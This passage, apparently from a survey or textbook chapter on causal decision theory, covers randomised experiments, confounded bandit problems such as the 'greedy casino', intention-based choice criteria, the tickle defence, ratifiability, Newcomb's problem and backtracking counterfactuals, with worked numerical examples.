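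A rule that allows experiments to refute a model must therefore drop at least one of these conditions. One remedy allows only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. Another counts an act as an intervention on a variable whenever it changes that variable in the required way, even if it also changes something else.

Under either of these rules, an experiment can refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, one type of cholesterol raises a measure of heart disease by 2 per unit and the other lowers it by 1. In past data, the measure rises by an average of 1/2 for each unit of total cholesterol. If someone raises the total by one unit by adding only the harmful type, the measure rises by 2. On the circular reading, this act was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone, so the result does not refute the model. On the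 other readings it was, so the model's prediction of 1/2 was wrong.

But these remedies can also lead to mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case in which every available act changes two variables together, in a way that makes the causal arrow between them seem reversed. Cheryl could make a similar mistake by treating each of her past breakfasts as an intervention only on what she ate. She would conclude that bananas cause migraines, because migraines were much more common on the days when she ate one.

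As a further remedy, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest counting only the simplest acts that bring about a given change. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart, and researchers pay similar people to try it. If the participants also take up strenuous exercise to protect themselves, the results no longer show what the person wanted to know. But the researchers can't require that nothing else change, because smokers have to carry lighters and take breaks. Counting only the simplest acts excludes the exercise and allows the lighters, but it requires a way to measure how simple an act is.

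Cheryl could get better evidence by randomising. If she tosses a coin each morning and always follows the result, the deficiency can't influence whether she eats a banana, and in the long run migraines will be equally common on days when she eats one and days when she doesn't. Papineau warns that randomising is not enough if the procedure disturbs something else, as when patients' anxiety about being assigned a drug at random interferes with how it works. Randomising also fails if Cheryl ignores the result on mornings when she badly wants a banana, because eating one will then again be evidence of the deficiency.

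## One's own inclination as evidence about hidden causes

Cheryl could lose some useful information by randomising her breakfasts. If she records only how the coin landed and whether she got a migraine, she leaves out whether she wanted a banana that morning, and wanting one is evidence of the deficiency. An agent that notices its inclination before it acts can use this kind of evidence, and sometimes it should act differently as a result.

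### The greedy casino

The standard example comes from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time. Sober gamblers go to M1 when the lights are steady and to M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers do the reverse. None of them know that drink and lights influence their choice. The casino does know, and its machines can detect drunkenness, so it sets the chance of winning separately for each situation:

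| Situation | Gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, steady lights | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking lights | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, steady lights | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking lights | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability 0.10 or 0.20, so they win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30 per cent. A state inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random and finds that M1 pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30. The figure for M2 is the same, so the casino passes the inspection.

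The two machines look equally good in both the casino's records and the inspector's trial. But a gambler who is about to play M1 must be in the first or the last situation, where M2 pays out with probability 0.50 or 0.40, so he would win 45 per cent of the time if he switched to M2. Likewise, a gambler who is about to play M2 would win 45 per cent of the time if he switched to M1. Every gambler should therefore play the machine he was not going to play, even if he never finds out what was influencing him.

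In a second version of the casino, M1 looks better in the records, but M2 looks slightly better in the trial. Gamblers who choose M1 win 40 per cent of the time and those who choose M2 win 15 per cent, but under random assignment M1 pays out 35 per cent of the time and M2 37.5 per cent. Gamblers inclined to play M1 would win 60 per cent of the time on M2, and those inclined to play M2 would win 30 per cent of the time on M1. If all gamblers switched from the machine they were inclined to play, they would win 45 per cent of the time, which is better than always playing M2.

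### The intention-based criterion

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent whose intended action is i should choose the act a that maximises

E[Y_a | intended action = i]

Here Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its expected value is the probability of winning. The calculation follows the usual three steps, with the intended action as the evidence. This is called the regret decision criterion because it compares what the agent is about to do with what it might later wish it had done.

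Maximising E[Y | do(a)] ignores the inclination. That quantity is an average over everyone, whatever they were inclined to do:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_i P(i) × E[Y_a | intended action = i]

For M2 this is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.30, which hides the difference between the two groups.

The criterion is closely related to a quantity that economists and statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. This is the average difference that a treatment made to the people who took it:

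E[Y_1 − Y_0 | X = 1]

For gamblers who play M1, the effect of playing it instead of M2 is 0.15 − 0.45 = −0.30. With two options, the criterion amounts to following an inclination if this effect is positive and going against it if the effect is negative.

In the earlier drug example, the drug raised survival among the treated patients, 74 per cent of whom survived, when about 60 per cent would have survived without it. It would have lowered survival among the untreated patients from 32 per cent to 5 per cent. Under the criterion, physicians should therefore follow their inclination in both groups, and 44 per cent of the population survives. An official who relied only on a randomised trial would ban the drug, and 40 per cent would survive.

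With two options, the records and the trial provide enough data to apply the criterion, using the same subtraction that gave the 60 per cent for the drug. If x is the chance of winning on M2 for gamblers inclined to play M1, then 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x, so x = 0.45.

This subtraction fails when there are more options. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, give the casino four machines. Each combination of drink and lights now draws gamblers to a different machine. They win 20 per cent of the time by following their inclination and 40 per cent when an inspector assigns them at random. The chances of winning are:

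| Inclined to play | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The gambler's best plan is to play the machine after his first choice, going from machine 3 back to machine 0. This wins 60 per cent of the time. If he avoided his first choice and picked at random among the other three, he would win about 47 per cent of the time. The records supply the diagonal of the table, and the trial supplies the average of each column. For the other three figures in each column, only the sum is known.

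Forney and colleagues prove that a gambler can estimate the missing figures by experiment. He stops just before playing, notes which machine he was about to play, then plays one chosen at random. After enough rounds, he can fill in the whole table with the average winnings for each combination of intended and actual machine.

### What the simulations found

Choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts is the textbook example of a multi-armed bandit problem. The player has to try each machine, or "arm", often enough to learn its payout without wasting too many rounds on bad ones. In Thompson sampling, a popular method, the program keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payout, draws one value from each, and plays the arm with the highest draw.

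Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested three versions of it in the two casinos, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. In each round the simulation drew the drink and the lights at random and worked out which machine the gambler would naturally have played. The first version ignored this inclination. The second kept separate estimates for each inclination. The third did the same, but also started with the recorded win rates for gamblers who followed their inclination, and it favoured whichever machine was ahead.

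The table gives each version's average regret, which is how many fewer wins it had over a whole run than a player who knew about the drink and the lights.

| Version | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses the inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Uses the inclination and the records | 0.94 | 4.71 |

In the first casino, the first version does about as well as guessing would. It wins each round with probability 0.30 when 0.45 was possible, so its expected shortfall over 1,000 rounds is 150 wins. More rounds do not help, because the two machines are equally good on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the method's regret as linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

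Most of the improvement comes from using the inclination at all. The further gain of about ten wins is harder to interpret. In a published review of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for the machine learning conference NIPS, an anonymous referee asked why only the third version had access to the records. The referee thought the second version should do at least as well with the same data.

In the four-machine casino, Forney and colleagues also gave a program the results of the inspector's trial. If the program has learnt how often machine 0 pays out for three of the four inclinations, it can subtract their contributions from the trial's average to estimate the fourth. Over 3,000 rounds, this reduced average regret from 65 to 42. A player who ignored his inclination would lose about 0.2 wins per round, or 600 in total.

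### When an inclination should change the choice

An inclination can be strong evidence about the outcome and still be irrelevant to the choice. Let u stand for the hidden causes, and compare two options, a and b, for an agent with inclination i:

E[Y_a − Y_b | i] = Σ_u P(u | i) × [Y_a(u) − Y_b(u)]

The inclination affects only the weights P(u | i). If the bracket has the same value for every u, the weights make no difference, because they add up to 1. The inclination can change the choice only if the effect of choosing a over b varies with the hidden causes.

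In Cheryl's original problem, her craving for a banana is evidence that she has the deficiency, but the banana is worth one unit to her whether or not she has it, so she should eat the banana.

In a variant of the story, bananas raise the probability of a migraine by 10 percentage points in people with the deficiency and do nothing to anyone else. A migraine has a value of −20 units, so eating a banana has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1 with the deficiency and +1 without it. Cheryl wants a banana on 26 per cent of mornings. On those mornings the probability of the deficiency is 0.69, and on the others it is 0.03.

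```
Wants a banana:          0.69 × (−1) + 0.31 × 1 = −0.38
Doesn't want a banana:   0.03 × (−1) + 0.97 × 1 = +0.94
Average over mornings:   0.20 × (−1) + 0.80 × 1 = +0.60
```

She should eat a banana only when she doesn't want one. This gains her 0.70 units per morning on average, compared with 0.60 if she always eats one.

An inclination can help an agent choose only if the effect of the action varies with it, but that variation is not sufficient. In an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, physicians give treatment 1 to the youngest 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 to the rest. Age also determines who recovers. With one choice of the example's numbers, the youngest 40 per cent of all patients would recover under treatment 0 and the youngest 30 per cent under treatment 1. The records make treatment 1 look better because none of the patients who receive treatment 0 recover.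 Yet among the patients to whom the physicians give treatment 1, 37.5 per cent recover, and 50 per cent would have recovered with treatment 0. The older patients would not recover with either treatment. The effect differs between the two groups, but treatment 0 is never the worse option, so an agent who knows the effects can ignore what the physicians intended.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) states a general theorem that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two are equally good if no hidden cause influences both the intention and the outcome. They can also be equally good when such a cause exists, as Cheryl and the clinic show.

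Learning from inclinations also has a drawback, because the agent has fewer observations for each combination of intention and act. With K options, the guaranteed limit on regret that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee derive is √K times the usual limit for a program that ignores intentions, so with four machines it is twice as large. If the agent's inclinations carry no information, learning from them raises this limit without any benefit.

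### Is this an ordinary question about action?

The referee who asked about the records also made a more basic objection, that if the player can observe his intention before pulling an arm, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a bandit problem in which the player sees some relevant information before each choice. Another referee suggested renaming the arms "intuition" and "counter-intuition", so that an ordinary algorithm would soon learn to pull "counter-intuition".

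The objection is correct as far as the choice is concerned. The counterfactual notation seems unavoidable only because a single variable, X, represents both the machine the gambler was about to play and the machine he plays. The expression P(win | do(X = M2), X = M1) then describes a gambler who plays both machines at once. If the intended action has a variable of its own, the contradiction disappears. The intention comes before the act, so the act cannot affect it, and by the rule for unaffected facts

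P(Y_a = y | i) = P(y | do(a), i)

This is the same fix as putting dates on the demand for tea. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl largely agreed in their reply, which NIPS published with the reviews, and wrote that treating intent as a context was the essence of their proposal.

Statisticians who avoid counterfactuals had already described the quantity this way. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) distinguishes the treatment someone is selected for from the treatment they receive. It then redefines the effect of treatment on the treated as the effect on those selected for treatment, which compares selected people who receive it with selected people who do not. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that an intention, when observable, can be used like any other fact about a patient.

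Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee argue that an intended action differs from the context in a contextual bandit because it exists only when the system runs undisturbed, and an intervention replaces it. That is true of a model that uses one variable for both the intended action and the action taken. But a gambler whom the inspector sends to M2 may still have wanted to play M1. A better model would include that inclination, even though the inspector has no record of it.

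The lasting contribution of the casino example therefore concerns how to run experiments. Suppose the inspector tests 4,000 gamblers, 1,000 for each combination of inclination and assigned machine. The wins are:

| | Assigned to M1 | Assigned to M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to play M1 | 150 | 450 |
| Inclined to play M2 | 450 | 150 |
| All gamblers | 600 | 600 |

If the inspector asks each gambler beforehand which machine he was going to play, the trial reveals the whole scheme. If the inspector doesn't ask, the trial gives only the bottom row, however large the sample. Randomising still correctly measures how well each machine pays on average, but the gambler standing at M1 needs to know how well each machine pays gamblers who were inclined to play M1.

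*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) points out that Philip Dawid, who developed the approach without counterfactuals, uses intention variables in intermediate steps and aims to remove them at the end. Without them, his framework cannot express the effect of treatment on the treated. The casino's gamblers can therefore do without counterfactuals only if they keep the intention in the model.

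### Several choices in a row

The criterion extends to agents that make a series of choices. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee consider a shop manager who decides in each period whether to reorder stock. Unrecorded factors influence both what the manager intends and how well each option works. In their example, the expected reward is 0.1 if the manager acts on the intention and 0.9 if a computer system does the opposite. The best system asks for the manager's intention every time and reverses it. A fully automatic system that looked only at the stock level would lose this information. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe the result as a trade-off between optimality and autonomy, and give a planning method for cases where the system is limited in how often it can consult a person.

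Their solution is to treat the stock level and the intended action together as the state, and then apply standard planning methods. This works because the hidden causes in their model are drawn afresh each period, so the current stock and intention contain all the relevant information about the past. The solution also supports the referee's view, since planning becomes routine once the intention is part of the state.

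Intentions are harder to use as evidence when one act influences the next intention. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) describes a driver whose car contains a computer that senses his decisions and can overrule them. If the driver makes a single decision, such as whether to turn the wheel left or right, the computer can estimate how well each direction works for each intention. But suppose he sets the turn signal before turning the wheel, and the computer changes the signal. His intention for the wheel is now a response to the changed signal, and what he would have intended had the computer left the signal alone remains unknown.

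The computer can still choose well because it observes each new intention before it has to decide about the wheel. But it cannot directly estimate how well a different pair of acts would have worked for drivers who would naturally have made a particular pair of choices. Skalnes leaves open whether some other procedure could recover this.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Like the host who altered Bob's guest list, the gambler can sample a counterfactual distribution by experiment. Each round gives a joint sample of the machine he intended to play and his winnings on the machine he actually played.

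In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) study which other counterfactual distributions experiments can sample. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical steps would draw samples from it, whatever the equations behind the causal graph. They assume that a unit, such as a patient or one round on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism only once. An experimenter who repeats the process is in effect using a new unit, because the hidden causes may have changed.

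Ordinary randomisation replaces the unit's natural choice. Counterfactual randomisation, as Raghavan and Bareinboim call it, leaves that choice in place so that it can be measured, and changes only the value that some of its effects receive. An experimenter can then sample the intended action together with Y_a, the outcome under action a, but cannot sample a gambler's winnings on both machines in the same round.

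One of their examples does not depend on introspection. A government wants to know whether a program that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalises red cars. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers may react to it. If the auditors gave people red or blue cars to drive, they could not separate this effect from the program's own response to colour. Instead, they let each car drive past in its real colour and then change the colour in the footage. The car's speed in the footage is still the speed it had in its real colour, so any difference in tickets must come from the program's response to the new colour.

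This result shows that someone can sometimes measure a quantity directly by collecting new data, even when existing data do not determine it. With more than two machines, the effect of treatment on the treated generally cannot be computed from records and ordinary trials, but the gambler can still measure it. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, a later paper (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), starts from samples of this new kind and examines which further counterfactual quantities they determine.

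### The tickle defence

Philosophers had discussed an agent's own inclinations as evidence decades earlier, largely because of Newcomb's problem. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells used such evidence to defend evidential decision theory, the conditioning rule, against the objection that, under this rule, people like Cheryl should avoid bananas to avoid bad news. Eells replied that the common cause would have to work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows her beliefs and desires gets no further evidence from the act itself. The argument became known as the tickle defence, after the "tickle", or felt urge to act, that the common cause is supposed to produce.

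In symbols, the defence assumes that P(u | i, a) = P(u | i), where i is the felt inclination. Suppose that the deficiency makes Cheryl eat bananas only by making her crave them, and that she notices a craving this morning. The craving raises the probability of a deficiency to 0.69, and her choice gives no further evidence about it. The probability of a migraine is 0.65 whatever she does. Conditioning on eating gives an expected utility of about −12.1, and conditioning on not eating gives −13.1, so the evidential rule now favours eating the banana, as the calculation with do(eat) did.

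This is the condition under which P(y | a, i) equals P(y | do(a), i), so in the casino, too, an evidential decision theorist who noticed his inclination would switch machines. He could not learn to do so from the records alone, because everybody who is inclined to play M1 does play it, so the records contain no data for estimating P(win | M2, inclined to M1).

The defence fails if the hidden cause also influences whether the agent gives in to the urge. Suppose that among people with a craving, those with the deficiency eat the banana 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Even after Cheryl notices her craving, eating the banana raises the probability of a deficiency from 0.69 to 0.80, and resisting lowers it to 0.31. The expected utilities of eating and resisting become about −13.8 and −7.0, so the evidential rule again favours resisting, although the banana still does no harm.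 Eells's reply works for agents who know every way the common cause influences their choice. Few people know that much about themselves, and critics could fairly say that a rule for rational choice should not depend on such knowledge.

### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the evidential theory, proposed a different remedy in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since something might intervene between the two. An option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has finally decided on it, performing it has at least as high an expected utility as performing any alternative. Jeffrey advised agents to choose ratifiable options.

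Ratifiability uses the same figures as the intention-based criterion. Each row of the next table compares carrying out a given intention with taking the other action instead. The casino figures are probabilities of winning, the drug figures are probabilities of surviving, and Cheryl's figures are expected utilities in her original problem.

| Intention | Carry it out | Do the other thing | Ratifiable? |
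|---|---|---|---|
| Casino: play M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | No |
| Casino: play M2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | No |
| Drug: treat | 0.74 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Drug: don't treat | 0.32 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Cheryl: eat the banana | −12.1 | −13.1 | Yes |
| Cheryl: don't eat it | −2.4 | −1.4 | No |

Jeffrey's ratifiability test gives the right answer for Cheryl, because eating is the only option she would still endorse after deciding on it. In the casino, neither option is ratifiable, so the gambler can't use the test to choose. The gambler can use the intention-based criterion, because it allows the act to differ from the intention.

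Whether the gambler can rely on that advice depends on whether the drink and the lights influence only his first inclination or also his final decision. If they influence only the first inclination, a gambler drawn to M1 who switches to M2 has no reason to switch back, because his first inclination still shows that he is in the first or the last of the four situations, where M2 is better. Jeffrey's supposition concerns the final decision. If the drink and the lights influence that too, settling on M2 is new evidence, and it may favour M1.

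### Where introspection may fail

An agent who uses the criterion must first identify the right inclination. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee note that people may change their minds several times while they deliberate, and that the intention that counts is the one they would have acted on without the interruption. That intention corresponds to the choices in the records. Experience can make it harder to identify. A gambler who has learnt to switch machines may begin to feel drawn to the better one from the start. If he mistakes this for his natural inclination and reverses it, he goes back to the machine where he wins 15 per cent of the time.

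People can also misjudge what they were about to do. Suppose a gambler identifies his inclination correctly with probability q, and that his mistakes have nothing to do with drink or lights. If he plays the machine opposite to the one he thinks he wanted, he wins with probability

0.45 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q)

This is 0.39 if he is right four times in five, and 0.30 if he is right only half the time.

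Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee cite psychological research on how often people are unaware of the reasons for their behaviour. This is not much of a problem for the gambler, who needs to know only which machine he wants. The example depends on his not knowing why. Observers may be able to detect a person's inclination without asking. Raghavan and Bareinboim mention physical gestures that reveal a choice before the person makes it, and the computer in Skalnes's car senses the driver's hands on the wheel.

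The method also requires the hidden causes to stay the same until the agent acts, because the inclination is evidence about their state when it arose. Skalnes assumes that the road conditions do not change between the driver's decision and the computer's correction. If the casino's lights changed at random while the gambler was reflecting, his inclination would no longer be evidence about which machine to choose, and he would win 30 per cent of the time whatever he did.

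An agent may not be able to act against an inclination that belongs to somebody else. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient's or doctor's decision. It suggests using whether each patient took the treatment assigned in the trial, which is also evidence about the hidden causes and is often recorded anyway.

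## Predictors and common causes: what an agent should hold fixed

A gambler at a slot machine can notice what he is inclined to do and then do something else. Suppose instead that someone has already predicted his final choice, including any second thoughts, and arranged the prizes based on that prediction.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, describes such a case. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. If it forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left that box empty. The player knows all of this. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

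Evidential decision theory conditions on the act:

```
One box:     0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0      = 990,000
Both boxes:  0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000  =  11,000
```

The player should therefore take one box. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025), following the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, notes that the same recommendation holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

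Causal decision theory intervenes on the act. Let p be the player's probability, before she chooses, that the opaque box is full. Her choice today can't change what the predictor did yesterday, so she uses p for both options:

```
One box:     p × 1,000,000
Both boxes:  p × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

A simple causal model of the problem has a confounder, the player's disposition D, which influences both the prediction and the act:

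```
Prediction = f(D, U1)
Act        = g(D, U2)
Payout     = 1,000,000 if Prediction is "one box", plus 1,000 if Act is "both"
```

U1 and U2 account for the rare cases in which the prediction doesn't match the act. The prediction is not a descendant of the act, so it is an unaffected fact.

The counterfactual procedure also holds the prediction fixed. Suppose the player took one box and found a million dollars. Abduction shows that the predictor expected her to take one box, so if she had taken both, she would have had $1,001,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the better choice on both the action question and the counterfactual question, and the dispute is about whether the player should hold the prediction fixed.

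### Gibbard and Harper's rule

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave causal decision theory one of its first formulations in 1978. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their rule, which Robert Stalnaker had also proposed. The value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ_O P(if I did A, O would result) × V(O)

where V(O) is how much the agent values outcome O. The rule uses the probability of a conditional statement, where evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability P(O | A).

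In a structural causal model, we can read "if I did a, y would result" as Y_a = y. The probability of this counterfactual is then P(y | do(a)), and Gibbard and Harper's rule becomes the one Pearl recommends. This agreement requires two assumptions.

One assumption behind the rule is that there is always a fact about which outcome would result. In Gallow's example, someone offers you a bet on a coin toss. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If no fact settles how the coin would land, then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false and have probability 0. The rule therefore gives the bet a value of 0 and permits you to take it. Structural causal models avoid this problem because the background variables settle every outcome. David Lewis avoided it by assuming only that there is a fact about what the chances would be.

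The other assumption is that the conditional doesn't backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* uses Kent Bach's example of someone who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This is backtracking, because we change an earlier event to fit a later one. A player in Newcomb's problem who reasons this way will think that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. The probability of "if I took one box, I would get a million" is then 0.99, and the rule gives the evidential figures of 990,000 and 11,000.

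*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English rules out this reading, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditionals don't backtrack. This makes the rule precise, but the player still needs a reason to use those conditionals rather than backtracking ones.

### How backtracking works

Where the usual, interventional counterfactual replaces an equation, a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background variables. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the first general definition for structural causal models. Their example has three equations:

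```
X = U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = X + Y + U_Z
```

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. To work out what would have happened if Y had been 3, we can intervene on Y, which leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. We can also backtrack, which means finding other background values that make X + U_Y equal 3. There are infinitely many, and the table shows three, with U_Z left at −1.

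| What changes | U_X | U_Y | X | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

To choose among altered backgrounds, the modeller specifies P_B(u* | u), the probability of each altered background u* given the actual background u. This distribution normally gives higher probability to backgrounds closer to the actual one. We first condition the pair (u, u*) on the known facts in the actual world and on the supposition in the altered world. We then sum over u to get probabilities for u* alone. Finally, we solve the unchanged equations with u*.

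Suppose the altered values follow normal distributions centred on the actual ones, and let r be the variance allowed for U_X divided by the variance allowed for U_Y. The expected value of Z is then 3 + r/(1 + r). This is close to 3, the interventional answer, if U_X can hardly change, and close to 4 if U_Y can hardly change.

For an agent who hasn't acted yet and has no other evidence, backtracking often amounts to ordinary conditioning. Suppose that, averaged over all actual backgrounds, each altered background u* has its usual probability P(u*). Then

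```
P_B(y* | x*) = P_B(x*, y*) / P_B(x*)
             = P(x, y) / P(x)
             = P(y | x)
```

The middle step holds because both worlds have the same equations and the same distribution over backgrounds. Under this condition, an agent who uses Gibbard and Harper's rule with backtracking conditionals follows evidential decision theory. She will take one box, and in Cheryl's position she would give up the banana to avoid a migraine, even though eating the banana doesn't cause the migraine.

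Backtracking also hides the direction of causation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare three models, in which X causes Y, Y causes X, or a common cause sets both to the same value. All three give the same backtracking counterfactuals. An agent who knows only these counterfactuals can't tell whether changing X would change Y, which is usually what she needs to know to decide what to do.

### Choosing what may vary

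Later work gives modellers more control over what changes in a counterfactual. In *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Vandenburgh returns to the firing squad in the case where there is no order and nobody shoots. If the court's order is the only background variable, then on the backtracking reading it is true that the captain would have signalled if rifleman A were to shoot. This is no longer true if we add a background variable that allows A to shoot on his own initiative, since that could also explain the shot.

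De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make this choice explicit. The modeller lists the background variables that may differ between the two worlds and fixes the rest at their actual values. If the list is too short, it may be impossible to make the supposition true. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, handle cases where the known facts leave several backgrounds possible. Their method moves the probability of those backgrounds to ones that make the supposition true, minimizing the average squared distance it moves. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, show that the same definition of causation can allow or forbid backtracking, depending on which facts we hold fixed. If we fix the whole background, nothing before the supposed event can change.

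In the model of Newcomb's problem above, what the player should do depends on which variables may change. Suppose she is disposed to take one box and wonders what would happen if she took both. If only U2 may change, she takes both boxes through an uncharacteristic slip, the prediction stays the same, and she gains $1,000. If only D may change, she was already disposed to take both boxes yesterday, the predictor noticed, and she loses nearly everything. So even a player who accepts backtracking has to decide which earlier facts to let vary with her choice.

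### When people backtrack

Much of the recent interest in backtracking concerns explanation. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses it to interpret machine learning models, where one may ask what different circumstances would have led to a different output. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish questions about an outside manipulation from questions about a different history under the same mechanisms.

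People seem to make a similar distinction. In experiments reviewed by von Kügelgen and colleagues, Gerstenberg and others (2013) found that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and that most don't backtrack when asked directly about its effects. Rips and Edwards found that people use the context, the wording and the reliability of the mechanism to infer how the supposed event would most likely have come about.

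In *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann found evidence that people also change earlier facts when the supposed event needs an explanation, and that they are more willing to give up some facts than others. For example, suppose it isn't raining and Bill has no umbrella. Some people hesitate to say it would still be dry if he were carrying one, because rain would explain why he had it, even though handing Bill an umbrella can't make it rain.

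These findings are about how people understand conditionals, but an agent can understand a conditional without having reason to act on it. Gallow (2021), in a draft of *Causal Counterfactuals Without Miracles or Backtracking*, imagines two people on top of a tall building with no safety net below. One warns the other that if he were to jump, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net. Both remarks sound true in context. But someone deciding whether to jump needs the first, because jumping won't put a net there.

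### Horgan's argument for one box

Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague and that we usually resolve the vagueness without backtracking, though special contexts call for it. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), an early contribution to this debate, the philosopher Terence Horgan argues that Newcomb's problem is one of those contexts. *against newcomb* describes how the argument developed.

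In later work, Horgan uses what he calls act-independent knowledge instead of counterfactuals. A player has this knowledge without relying on any evidence about which option she will take. She knows in this way that the prediction will very probably match her act, so she can disregard the two outcomes in which it doesn't. The remaining outcomes are a million dollars for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

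When the predictor is certain to be right, Horgan can put the argument in terms of the player's powers. She can take one box or both, but she can't make the prediction false. It is therefore within her power to take one box and get $1,000,000, but not to take both and get $1,001,000. A two-boxer can reply in the same terms. The opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, the player has the power to get either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and if it is empty, either nothing or $1,000. In both cases she gets more by taking both boxes.

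The two-boxer holds the prediction fixed, while Horgan holds fixed that the prediction is correct. In the causal model, the prediction is correct exactly when the act matches it, so its correctness depends on the act and is an affected fact, like the prisoner's death. By the standards of the interventional procedure, Horgan makes the same mistake as someone who infers from the prisoner's death that the prisoner would have died whatever the riflemen did.

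Horgan could answer that this begs the question, because those standards are the ones in dispute. The player's evidence is mostly about whether predictions match choices, since she has a long record of correct predictions and no direct evidence about what is in the box. In the end, Horgan concludes that the problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict. One is to maximise expected utility, and the other is to take an option that is better in every possible state. He doesn't claim that one-boxing is the only rational choice.

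*Against newcomb* rejects Horgan's starting point. It argues that to know the prediction will match the act, the player must know both or know a mechanism linking their causes. If the mechanism settles her act regardless of her deliberation, she has no decision to make. If her deliberation can still affect the act, she can't know that the prediction will match. This seems too strong. We can be confident that a good thermometer will match tomorrow's temperature without knowing either value, and a predictor may be accurate because it foresees how the player will deliberate.

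John Martin Fischer thinks two-boxers can accept that the prediction would have been different if they had chosen differently, and still take both boxes because taking both is better whatever the opaque box contains. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this doesn't work. If the contents would have been different, it is hard to see why the player should compare her options as though they would be the same.

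*Two-boxing is irrational* defends taking one box while granting that the non-backtracking conditionals are true. Once a player has decided to take both boxes, she expects to get $1,000. Her only advantage is that she will get more than she would have got with one box. The paper argues that the aim of getting more than she would have got justifies an act only if it leads to a further aim that the agent can describe without "would". For example, a businessman may want to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place. If he thinks the rival would have earned a million, he has the ordinary aim of earning more than a million. The committed two-boxer thinks she would get nothing by taking one box, so her ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box.

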